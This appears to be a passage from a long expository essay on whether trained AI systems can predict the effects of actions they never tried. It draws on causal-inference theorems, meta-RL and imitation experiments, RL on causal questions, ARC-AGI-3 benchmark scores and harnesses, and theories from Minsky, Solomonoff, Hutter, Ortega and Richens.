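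*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a case where ignoring a question from the top level of the hierarchy does reduce reward. A casino has two slot machines that can detect whether a gambler is drunk. The casino can also predict which machine each gambler will naturally choose, because it has discovered that the choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Gamblers don't know that drunkenness and blinking influence them. The four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not blinking are equally likely, and the casino sets the chance of winning as follows.

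| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Chance of winning on that machine | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and inspectors check this by paying gamblers to play a machine picked at random. Each of the two machines then pays out 30% of the time, so the casino passes. Standard learning algorithms, including ε-greedy, compare the machines' average payouts. Since the averages are equal, these algorithms do no better than tossing a coin, however long they run.

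A better strategy is to notice which machine one is about to play and then play the other one. Among gamblers who intend to play machine 1, half are sober and half are drunk. If they stay with it they win 15% of the time, and if they switch they win 45% of the time. The same is true of gamblers who intend to play machine 2. In 1,000 games, a gambler would expect to win 150 by following inclination, 300 by tossing a coin and 450 by going against inclination. In symbols, the gambler should choose the machine a that maximizes

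E(Y_a | intended machine = x),

where Y_a is the result of playing machine a. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl suggest learning these values by interrupting the agent just before it acts, recording its intention, and then having it play a machine picked at random. In their simulations, a standard algorithm that they had adapted to use this rule learned to play well.

This question is at the level of imagining in Pearl's hierarchy, because it concerns what would happen if gamblers who are about to do one thing did another. In Schulte and Poupart's terms, it is a what-if question rather than a hindsight question, since nobody knows the result of the game yet. Their assumptions fail in the casino because the gambler does not observe what influences the choice. Once the agent records its intention along with its other observations, it can try both machines under each intention and compare the results,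 which is ordinary RL. In this example, knowing about the drink and the lights as well would not raise the winnings above 45%.

Schulte and Poupart doubt that many artificial agents are in the gambler's position, because a program's inputs determine what it does and a learner that runs the program has access to those inputs. People may have less access to what determines their decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 introduction cites neuroscience research suggesting that unconscious brain activity can influence a decision several seconds before the person is aware of making it. The casino example shows that an agent can lose reward by failing to observe what influences its own choices, and people seem at least as likely as machines to do this.

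### Which learners the theorems apply to

Collapse is defined "for every model M", so it requires the data to single out the right answer from all possible causal models. A learner that rules out some models in advance has fewer to distinguish between, so its data may be sufficient. For example, if a doctor knows that two drugs don't interact, the results for each drug alone determine the effect of taking both.

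These theorems don't depend on how the learner works, so they apply equally to an RL system, a statistician with a causal diagram, and a child. None of them involves neural networks, and only Schulte and Poupart's involves reward. A human doctor who had only the recovery rates of 50%, 70% and 70% could not deduce whether the combination would cure 90% of patients or 20%. Doctors often make good predictions about such combinations because they know something about how each drug works in the body. Researchers learned this from other experiments, and it applies to the new combination only if the same mechanisms still operate.

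Bareinboim and colleagues write in the 2026 introduction that more data, memory and computation will not solve every decision problem. This is true of a learner without assumptions, but every trained system has some. A neural network always predicts something about an action outside its data, and its design and earlier training make some predictions more likely than others. Whether designers have to supply the right assumptions or training can produce them is a separate dispute. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves say that the weaknesses of current systems are not a fundamental obstacle to progress.

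The critics are therefore right that the results of tried actions don't determine the effects of every untried action, but this limit applies to people too, as Hume's problem of induction does. The theorems cannot show whether people make more reliable assumptions about untried actions than trained systems do. To find out, we have to compare people's predictions with those of the systems.

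## What trained systems do with interventions they never made

To compare trained systems with people on untried actions, we need problems whose answers are not already in the systems' training data. Researchers have used small artificial causal systems with random connections, and video games that come without instructions. What a test shows depends on what is new in it. A push is a new kind of action for a robot that has only pulled, whereas an unplayed chess move only rearranges familiar ones. If the system may try the action before being scored, its score reflects how well it experiments as well as how well it predicts.

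### Agents that practised on many causal problems

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether model-free RL could teach an agent to reason about causes without being given a causal model. They trained a neural network on many small problems, each with its own causal structure, and tested it on structures it had not seen in training. They froze the network's weights before the test, so it could learn about a new problem only by keeping track of what had happened so far in that problem.

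Each problem had five variables in a fixed order. Each variable could raise, lower or have no effect on each later one, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible arrangements. The researchers kept 408 of these for the test and made sure none was a relabelled copy of a training problem. The agent saw only four of the variables, so the hidden fifth could act as a confounder.

In the main version, the agent had four turns to set a visible variable to +5 and observe the others. In the quiz that followed, the environment set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked the variable it expected to have the highest value and received that variable's value as its reward. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, because one of the four visible variables was at −5 and the others averaged 0. An agent could raise this to 0 by avoiding the variable at −5, but to do consistently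 better it had to work out how the −5 would affect the others.

Suppose setting A to +5 changes B to about −5. A evidently moves B in the opposite direction, so if the environment sets A to −5, B should rise to about +5 and the agent should pick B. The agent has never seen A set to −5 in this problem, so the quiz tests the agent on an untried intervention.

In another version, the agent could not set any variable and could only ask to see a case in which a chosen variable happened to be 5. It still earned more than a program that used the exact correlations but treated seeing as doing (p = 0.00006, where p is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance). The agent was ahead only when the variable in the quiz had a cause of its own, which is when seeing and doing differ, as with rain and umbrellas. This doesn't violate the causal hierarchy theorem, because the fixed order meant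 that causes always came before their effects in the list. The agent could have learned this in training, and an assumption of this kind lets a learner infer causes from correlations.

Being able to set variables helped only slightly overall (p = 0.06). It helped much more when the hidden variable was a confounder (p = 0.00001), as the theory predicts.

Dasgupta and colleagues also tested hindsight counterfactuals. They reused the random noise from the agent's last turn and asked which variable would have been highest on that turn if the environment had instead set a variable to −5. Suppose two variables both average 0, but on the last turn one was 0.1 and the other −0.1. An agent that remembers this should pick the one that was 0.1, provided neither the old intervention nor the new one affects them. The trained agent earned more reward than one that faced fresh noise (p = 0.00002), and its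 advantage came from problems in which variables tied on average. So RL can teach an agent to answer simple hindsight questions. This worked because the simulator could replay the noise and reward the right answer, and a hospital can't do that for a patient who has already had heart failure.

The agent had not tried −5 in any test problem before being quizzed on it, but every training problem had also ended with a −5 quiz. From those quizzes it could learn that the effect of −5 mirrors the effect of +5. This rule holds for rods but not for string. An agent that expected it to hold, and saw a 5 cm pull on a string move a block 5 cm, would wrongly predict that a 5 cm push would move the block back 5 cm. Training that included string-like connections would weaken the expectation, but if half of the connections were string-like and looked the same as the others, the agent would again have only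 even odds of being right. RL did give these agents assumptions about actions they had not tried in a problem. The assumptions were good because the test problems followed the same kind of rules as the training problems.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

A language model's pretraining is closer to reading about experiments than to performing them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a learner could become a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments. Their agents learned by imitation, without RL, so the results are relevant to the case for pretraining.

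The experiment again used five variables, A to E, with random connections that changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the connections from the results, and then took the best action for raising a particular variable. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions. In the training data, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to raise E. The network had no built-in assumption that the variables were interchangeable, since each had its own input and action.

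The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether it was using any of four shortcuts, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of the shortcuts. The agent also handled tests with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant. Even when those five had never appeared together in training, it experimented on each of them once and ignored the rest.

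The causal connection was new, but the action of setting D was familiar. The agent also tried that action on the new system before it had to use it, and a follow-up experiment showed that watching without intervening was not enough. Silver and Sutton reply to the critics that an agent can try the missing action. The result supports that reply and extends it to agents that learned from records how to experiment. It doesn't show that the agent could have predicted the effect of D on E without a trial, which was impossible because the connections were random.

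Imitation can go badly wrong when an expert knows something that the records omit, as Ortega and colleagues showed with the prize and the frog. Lampinen's expert started each episode knowing nothing the agent didn't, and learned everything through experiments the agent could see. Because the agent saw all the evidence behind each action, it had no reason to mistake its own guesses for knowledge. Some human writing, such as a good laboratory report, also shows the evidence behind each action, but people write down many decisions without saying what they knew.

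In a harder environment, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined the reward, but the agent wasn't told which. It had a wand that could change an object's features, so it could, for example, make one object the only square in the room and pick it up to test whether shape determined the reward. After three such experiments it lost the wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way. Agents learned the task much more readily if they also had to predict short explanations, such as that the object was correct because it was uniquely square.

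Explanations mattered even more when the data fitted more than one rule. In one training set, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards fitted all three rules equally well, just as the robot's million pulls fitted both a rod and a string. The agents then had to choose when a different object was unique in each property. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied an assumption that the rewards could not, and supporters of scale hope human writing will do the same for language models.

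Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever counted, for instance colour and shape. In the test, the third property counted, which in this case would be texture. Chinchilla could solve this only if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Its training text could not have contained the answer, because the experimenters chose it, but the model had certainly learned from text what texture is. The researchers had selected the prompts for good performance on the two familiar properties, so the result shows what the model could do with carefully chosen prompts. They warn that all their environments were small and allowed few kinds of experiment, and they expect active training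 to produce more robust strategies than imitation.

### RL on causal calculations

Developers now apply RL to language models on a large scale, so it matters whether RL improves the models' causal reasoning. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each question described a causal model of ten yes-or-no variables, with all its probabilities, and tested reasoning at one level of Pearl's hierarchy.

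A two-variable example shows what the models had to get right. Suppose A is true 30% of the time, and B is true 90% of the time when A is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If we see that B is true, the probability of A is

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 66%.

If we make B true ourselves, the probability of A stays at 30%. A model that confuses seeing with doing will answer 66% to both questions. Lu and colleagues accepted an answer only if it was within one percentage point of the correct value. Their main analysis left out questions like the second, in which the observation or intervention did not measurably change the probability asked about.

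The experiments compared RL with supervised training, in which the model learns directly from correct answers, on three levels of question: seeing, doing and hindsight. For the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, RL did better on seeing and doing questions when training and test used the same level, and it also did better when they used different levels. Supervised training did better on hindsight questions at every model size when the model had trained on them. With 3 billion parameters, it did better at all three levels.

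The smallest models failed because their reasoning was too rarely correct for RL to reinforce it, and because a fifth of the reward was for putting the answer in the right format, which they could earn without reasoning. Before RL, they tried to work through the calculation in steps but seldom reached the right answer. After RL, they skipped the steps and answered at once. The larger models could solve some of the questions even before RL. Training made them more likely to eliminate variables one at a time instead of listing combinations of values, and ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. It also reduced mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation.

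The models in this comparison differed in more than their training, because in the main experiments the RL models wrote out their reasoning while the supervised ones gave only a final answer. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned in steps without extra training beat one that had supervised training but answered directly, so writing out the steps helps a great deal by itself. A later section covers whether RL adds abilities that a pretrained model lacks.

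In this study, training on one level of the causal hierarchy improved performance on another, and the gap between models trained on the tested level and models that were not generally shrank as model size increased. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns missing information, and every prompt included a complete causal model with everything needed to work out an intervention's effects. The interventions were new combinations of familiar parts. The study therefore supports only the claim that RL can improve how a sufficiently capable model uses a causal model it already has. That claim does not cover a robot that has never pushed anything, because the robot lacks the part of the causal model that describes pushing.

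*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that existing tests of hindsight questions tend to skip the step in which the model infers hidden circumstances from what happened. This turns them into questions about interventions and makes models look better than they are. The paper's own tests use short computer programs. For example, a program might add a hidden number to its input if the input is above 3, and subtract the hidden number otherwise. The model is told that the program printed 9 when given 5, and is asked what it would have printed if given 2. The hidden number must be 4, so the answer is −2. If the question stated the hidden number, the model could run the program on the new input without inferring anything from the first result.

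The paper trains models on programs with if-else conditions like this one, then tests them on programs with loops and on math word problems. It concludes that RL is a promising way to improve such reasoning. Lu and colleagues' result is less optimistic, but their hindsight questions could involve up to 30 linked quantities, so the studies may differ mainly in how hard the calculation is. The loops and word problems are new settings, but they require the same three steps of inference, and a model can find the hidden number from the question without knowing anything about the world.

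### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not provide the player with the causal model. The player has to discover the instructions and goals of its 135 turn-based games by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games rely only on "core knowledge", basic notions such as objects and counting that people bring to any new situation. People with no preparation have solved all of the games. ARC Prize keeps some hidden so that developers cannot train a model to memorize them.

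The scoring rewards economy. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model scores 25%. If it needed 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so a model may think for as long as it likes between them.

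A player who tried every sequence of moves would score almost nothing. With four controls, there are about a million sequences of ten moves, and a person may solve a level with one of the first few she tries. To match her, a model has to choose informative actions, work out a rule from the results, and use the rule to predict the effects of sequences it has never tried.

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The scores then rose very quickly.

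| Reported | Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | Set-up with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

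Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.43% only three months earlier. He predicted that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. ARC Prize published the September figures itself. The December figures are less certain because they come from a short news article, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), about results the foundation had released two days earlier.

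### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the state of the game to the model, sends the model's choice back, and determines what the model can remember from one action to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between actions and condenses long histories to fit.

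The standard test of GPT-5.6 Sol discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% when it retained the reasoning and condensed the history. The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The size of the overall gain is unclear. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold increase, but 38.3% is nearly five times the standard test's 7.8%, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

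The scoring formula heavily penalizes forgetting. If a person solves a level in 20 actions, and a model takes 25 because it spends 5 retesting things it had already found out, the model scores (20/25)², or 64%. A score of 62.7% could therefore come from a model that solves every level a little inefficiently, or from one that solves some levels perfectly and others not at all.

GPT-6 Astra's other results also suggest that memory was its main problem. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range, so extra reasoning made little difference once the model could keep what it had worked out. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won an ARC Prize award for the related idea of giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and letting it search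 that record with code.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the software too much credit for the higher score. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol much the same memory features and it reached only 38.3%, so most of the gap between that and 99.9% must come from the newer model. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. The standard score is still better for comparing companies, because each model gets the same tools.

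The adapter score is the more relevant of the two to the argument about untried actions, because people remember what they have tried. A robot that forgot the result of its last push would have to keep pushing, no matter what it knew about string. Neither harness gives the model information about how a game works.

### What the games show about prediction

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer than people, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. ARC Prize also observed Astra writing each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and using them to plan. Astra evidently built a world model of each game from a few actions and relied on it for sequences it had not tried.

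These results count against the critics' claim that RL, even after pretraining, leaves a system without reliable assumptions about untried actions. In games of this kind, a trained system now needs no more experiments than a person does, and people's assumptions also go beyond their evidence. Results on the same benchmark in March 2026 would have supported the opposite conclusion.

We can't tell how much of the improvement is due to RL, because the companies have not published enough about their training to separate its effect from that of pretraining or human demonstrations. We also don't know how unfamiliar the games still are. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the hidden ones. The same could be true of every later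 model. For a model trained that way, the games would be new combinations of familiar mechanics, like new positions in chess.

The same article describes a separate test that supports this suspicion. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit a model trained on data from the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

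In the first of these puzzles, Opus 5 clearly predicted the effects of actions it had not tried. It had not learned the rules by experiment, so it must have recognized them from other games. The second puzzle suggests that such recognition can lead to errors when the resemblance is misleading. Two puzzles are very little evidence, but they show why a high average score can hide a weakness in the cases that the critics have in mind.

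Assumptions that people build into a system for one game can fail completely in the next. The Decoder reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that researchers had written for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could not replace the designers' assumptions when they stopped being true. Astra had no such help, so its success on many different games is better evidence of a general ability to learn rules.

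ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence and, according to ASCII.jp, describes the benchmark as a limited evaluation in closed environments. Every game has fixed controls, rules that somebody wrote, and a solution that people can find. The foundation plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### Scoring the first push

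All of these experiments ran in software, and most let the system try an action before its choice counted. Researchers could test the critics' claim about string more directly by scoring a robot's predictions before its first push. The robot would look at a varied set of unfamiliar objects and pull each one, then predict how far a push would move a block. People would make the same predictions from the same pulls and camera images.

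Some objects should look like string but behave like rods, such as a frozen rope, so that the usual answer would be wrong. Others should be made of new materials that no text describes, though the robot might still use what text says about stiffness in general, as a person would.

Suppose people predicted 90% of the pushes correctly and the robot 55%, but the robot caught up after pushing each object once. It would be good at experimenting but poor at prediction, which would matter whenever a first push could break something. If it matched people on the first push, critics could no longer use the string example to distinguish people from machines. The hardest case would be a robot trained only on pulls, with no text or pushes, because it would have to get its expectations about pushing from its design or from what it had learned about materials by pulling.

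## Whether causal understanding must be built in or can be learned

A robot that has pulled many objects but never pushed one will still expect something to happen on its first push. Pulling on a rod and pulling on a string give the same results, so the robot's expectation about pushing must come from an assumption it didn't get from pulling. Engineers could have built that assumption in, or the robot could have learned it from earlier training on other things. Pearl and Minsky both thought that machines would need a good deal of built-in structure. Supporters of scale expect training to produce whatever structure a machine needs.

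### Why baby-machines stopped improving

In the 2005 chapter that mentions string, Minsky discussed a "baby-machine", a robot with sensors and motors that would start with simple if-then rules and learn the rest by interacting with the world, as an infant does. Several projects had tried to build one, but each made progress at first and then stopped extending itself. Minsky suspected that this usually happened because the programs failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge.

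For example, a robot could store what it knows as a list of actions and their results. However many pulls it adds to the list, it still can't predict the result of a push. To do that, it needs to describe objects by properties, such as stiffness, that affect many actions at once. Minsky also gave a reason why a machine might never make this switch: a new technique works worse than a familiar one until its user becomes proficient. Suppose the robot scores 80 points a day with its list, and that describing objects by their stiffness would score 60 points a day for the first month and 95 after that. A learner that keeps whichever method scored more last week will go back to the list.

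Minsky thought that human babies avoid this because they begin with "intricate ways to learn", including ways to construct new kinds of thinking. He suggested that anyone who disagreed try teaching a kitten to read or do calculus. A kitten can grow up in the same house as a child, so experience alone does not explain the difference. But the comparison does not show what the child has that the kitten lacks. It could be a causal model, or a larger brain or better learning rule that contains no knowledge of causes. Minsky rejected only machines that start from scratch, and thought that a machine with the right equipment might learn as a baby does.

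His view of neural networks has held up less well. He expected that large networks would never develop "much cleverness" unless people added further levels to interpret the numbers that store the networks' knowledge. Yet ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra, a language model built on a large network, writing the rules of unfamiliar games in its own logical shorthand. But Astra had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it did not start from scratch either.

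### Causal models that people supply

Pearl and Bareinboim would give a machine an explicit causal model. Their theory of transportability shows how to use such a model to apply results from one setting to another. Suppose that in a trial at one hospital, 80% of young patients and 40% of older ones recover on a drug. At a second hospital, 10% of patients are young. If the hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, we can predict that 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40%, or 44%, of patients there would recover on the drug, although none of them has taken it.

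Someone who knows the hospitals supplies the condition that they differ only in age. The theory works out what follows from such knowledge but does not produce it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, also point out that the theory deals only with assumptions about which variables affect which others. Neural networks can exploit many other kinds of regularity, so the theory does not show that a machine needs causal assumptions to cope with a new setting.

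Engineers could try to write down everything a machine should assume. Minsky estimated that a person knows perhaps a million things in each of a few dozen areas of life, so a machine that reasons like a person might need only a few tens of millions of items. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had been cataloguing such items since 1984. But a catalogue can include only what the people writing it know. If a robot picks up a new material that nobody has described, the catalogue can help only through general principles, such as that floppy things crumple. People learned those principles from experience, or inherited them from ancestors whom natural selection had shaped. Building them into a machine saves it from learning them, but does not show that a machine could not learn them.

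### A preference for short programs

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an assumption that would serve for every subject, that shorter explanations are more probable. An explanation here is a computer program that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds on a version of the method in which the probability of a record x is

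M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) × p(x),

where the sum runs over all programs p, and p(x) is the probability that program p gives to the record. As observations come in, programs that gave them a low probability lose weight by Bayes' rule.

In the robot's case, a program for a rod has to specify that the block moves as far as the hand does. A program for a string also has to specify that the block stays put when the hand moves towards it. If the first takes 100 bits and the second 110, the odds start at 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of a rod. Both programs predict every pull equally well, so a million pulls leave the odds unchanged. The robot is therefore 99.9% sure that a push will move the block, even if it is holding a string. As we saw earlier, a single push typically gives odds of about 270,000 to 1 in favour of a string. Combined with the starting odds, that would leave about 260 to 1 in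 favour of a string.

The method does better if the robot has had more varied experience. Suppose it has also lifted many other objects, and half of them sagged. Without a rule for which ones sag, recording each case takes 1 bit. A rule that represents fibrous objects as chains of loosely joined pieces might take 60 bits and predict every case. After 100 objects, the rule has saved 40 bits, which makes it about a trillion times as probable as having no rule. Such a chain also crumples when the robot pushes it, and predicting this takes no extra bits. The shortest explanation of actions the robot has tried can therefore correctly predict the result of one it hasn't.

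If one of the programs describes the world correctly, the predictions of Solomonoff's method can differ seriously from that program's only a limited number of times, and the limit depends on the program's length. This guarantee covers only predictions that are later tested, so a robot that only ever pulls may never correct a false belief about pushing.

### What the preference leaves open

A program's length depends on the programming language. A language with a ready-made command for slack links could make the string program 10 bits shorter than the rod program, and the odds would start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of a string. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But a learner predicting the result of the first push has no such data, unless other experience bears on the question, so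 the choice of language builds in an assumption about whether the link is a string or a rod.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found a similar problem in ordinary language. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is observed before a certain date and is green, or if it is not observed by then and is blue. Every green emerald observed before that date is also grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about later emeralds. "Green" seems simpler only because we are used to it. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define "green".

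Another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, showed that no program can learn every pattern that a program can generate. For any program that predicts whether the next push will move a block, there is a possible world in which the block stays still whenever the program rates movement as more likely than not, and moves otherwise. A computer could generate this world by running the program and doing the opposite of what it predicts, yet the program would be wrong every time. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no computer can carry it out in full.

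A real learner can learn only a limited range of worlds. Ortega cites a result that a procedure guaranteed to learn every world describable in up to n bits must itself have a length at least proportional to n. This partly supports Minsky, since a learner that can cope with complicated worlds can't be very simple. But the result doesn't determine whether engineers must write that complexity or a short program can acquire it from a large amount of training data.

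Some researchers equate general intelligence with this kind of induction, or with compressing data into short descriptions. Critics object that the argument for it is circular, because the proof that preferring short programs leads to the truth assumes that the world follows a pattern some program can generate, which is itself an assumption about unobserved cases. They are right, but Hume's argument implies that any method of induction will have some such gap. Critics also object that people do more than extrapolate, since they form concepts, deduce consequences and decide which kind of simplicity matters for a particular problem. This objection has less force because Solomonoff's list includes every program, and some of those programs form concepts and carry out deductions. Still, it shows that calling intelligence compression tells an engineer very little about how to build an intelligent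 system or a good compressor.

### AIXI and the first push

Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with reward in a theoretical agent called AIXI. For each possible plan, AIXI calculates the reward it would receive in every world that fits its record, and averages these rewards using the programs' weights. It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest average, observes the result, and repeats the calculation. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it shows what an RL agent could do with unlimited computation and no built-in assumptions beyond a programming language and a preference for short programs.

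In the earlier example, pushing a block takes the robot 1 point of effort and walking round to pull it takes 4. If AIXI's language makes a rod 1,024 times as likely as a string, AIXI will push at once, find that the string crumples, and walk round from then on. If the language makes a string 1,024 times as likely as a rod, the formula from that example makes a trial push worthwhile only if AIXI has at least 342 blocks to move with the same object. And if worlds in which pushing destroys the robot have very short descriptions in the language, AIXI might never push, and so never discover that pushing is harmless. Even an ideal RL agent can therefore depend on its starting assumptions for ever, because they determine which actions it tries.

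### Ortega's alternative to reward

Ortega, whose earlier work with colleagues included the example of the prize and the frog, thinks that reward is the wrong starting point. He argues that people acquire much of their purposeful behaviour from what others do and say, often without any explicit reward. In Ortega's theory, every program generates a complete history, including the agent's actions as well as the world's responses. The agent picks a program at random, with probabilities given by the current weights, and does what that program would do next. It then updates the weights by the rule

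new weight ∝ old weight × P(response | history, action).

The rule leaves out the probability that each program assigned to the agent's own action. An agent that follows the rule therefore cannot repeat the mistake of the model with the two boxes, which treated its own choices as evidence.

His main theorem applies to a situation like working through an exercise book where a coin toss decides whether each answer is printed or left blank. The agent has to fill in the blanks and can't tell beforehand where they will be. If each question has one right answer, the expected number of mistakes over an endless series of questions is finite. With a fair coin and a world generated by a 110-bit program, the expected number is at most 110 × ln 2, or about 76. If the agent has to answer 90% of the questions itself, the limit is nine times as high, or about 690. New questions can keep appearing, so the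 agent must eventually answer most of them correctly at the first attempt.

This proves that a learner can generalize to cases it has not met, using assumptions it took from other people's answers. But the proof does not establish when the last mistake will occur, and the first push on a string could be one of the 76 mistakes. The proof fails if the printed answers are a biased selection or if the agent can tell which answers it will have to supply. Human writing is biased in this way, since people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Ortega also accepts that when two programs agree about everything the agent has observed, only an action for which they predict different results, such as a push, can distinguish them.

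### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know if it already copes well with change. Their agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment of linked variables. Someone then intervenes on the variables and tells the agent what has changed, but gives it no chance to practise. They proved that, for almost all environments of the kind they considered, if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its score. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstructed model is slightly inaccurate and may omit weak causes.

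The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a street is wet, and the street is normally wet 70% of the time. We tell the agent that we will dry the street with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The street will then be wet with probability 0.7 × (1 − m), so the best guess changes from wet to dry when m passes 2/7, or about 29%. Someone who saw only the guesses could work back from 29% to the original 70%.

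Next we turn on a sprinkler and repeat the test. If the agent now switches at 50%, its guesses imply that the sprinkler always makes the street wet. If we open some umbrellas instead and the agent still switches at 29%, its guesses imply that umbrellas have no effect on the street. Enough tests of this kind reveal the whole causal model.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions he must already know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would have to know the same things. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its score. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this assumption, but it currently excludes most RL tasks, where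 the agent acts to change its environment.

### Agents that act over many steps

A later theorem does cover agents whose actions change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which it can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, including choices between alternatives. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the probability that an action in a given state has a particular result, then one can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

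√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a result with a probability of 80% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 19 percentage points when n = 11, and at most 6 points when n = 101. So the longer the tasks an agent can handle, the more accurate the world model in its policy has to be.

The proof gives the agent a choice of bets. For example, a robot that has to push a block 100 times must commit in advance to one of two goals: that the block moves on at most r pushes, or that it moves on more than r. If a push works 80% of the time, the best agent will choose "more than r" when r is well below 80 and "at most r" when r is well above it. The value of r at which the agent switches reveals the probability P that a push works. If the robot pushes with a string, the block never moves, so a bet on "more than r" would always fail. Any robot that meets the theorem's standard must therefore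 choose "at most r", which is why the formula allows no error when P is 0 or 1.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent does not need a world model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. They tested the main result on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. The agents had learned from random actions, so the experiment shows that a policy can contain a world model, but not that it can predict the effect of an action nobody has tried. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general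 agents and to environments the agent sees only in part.

### Why the theorems help both sides

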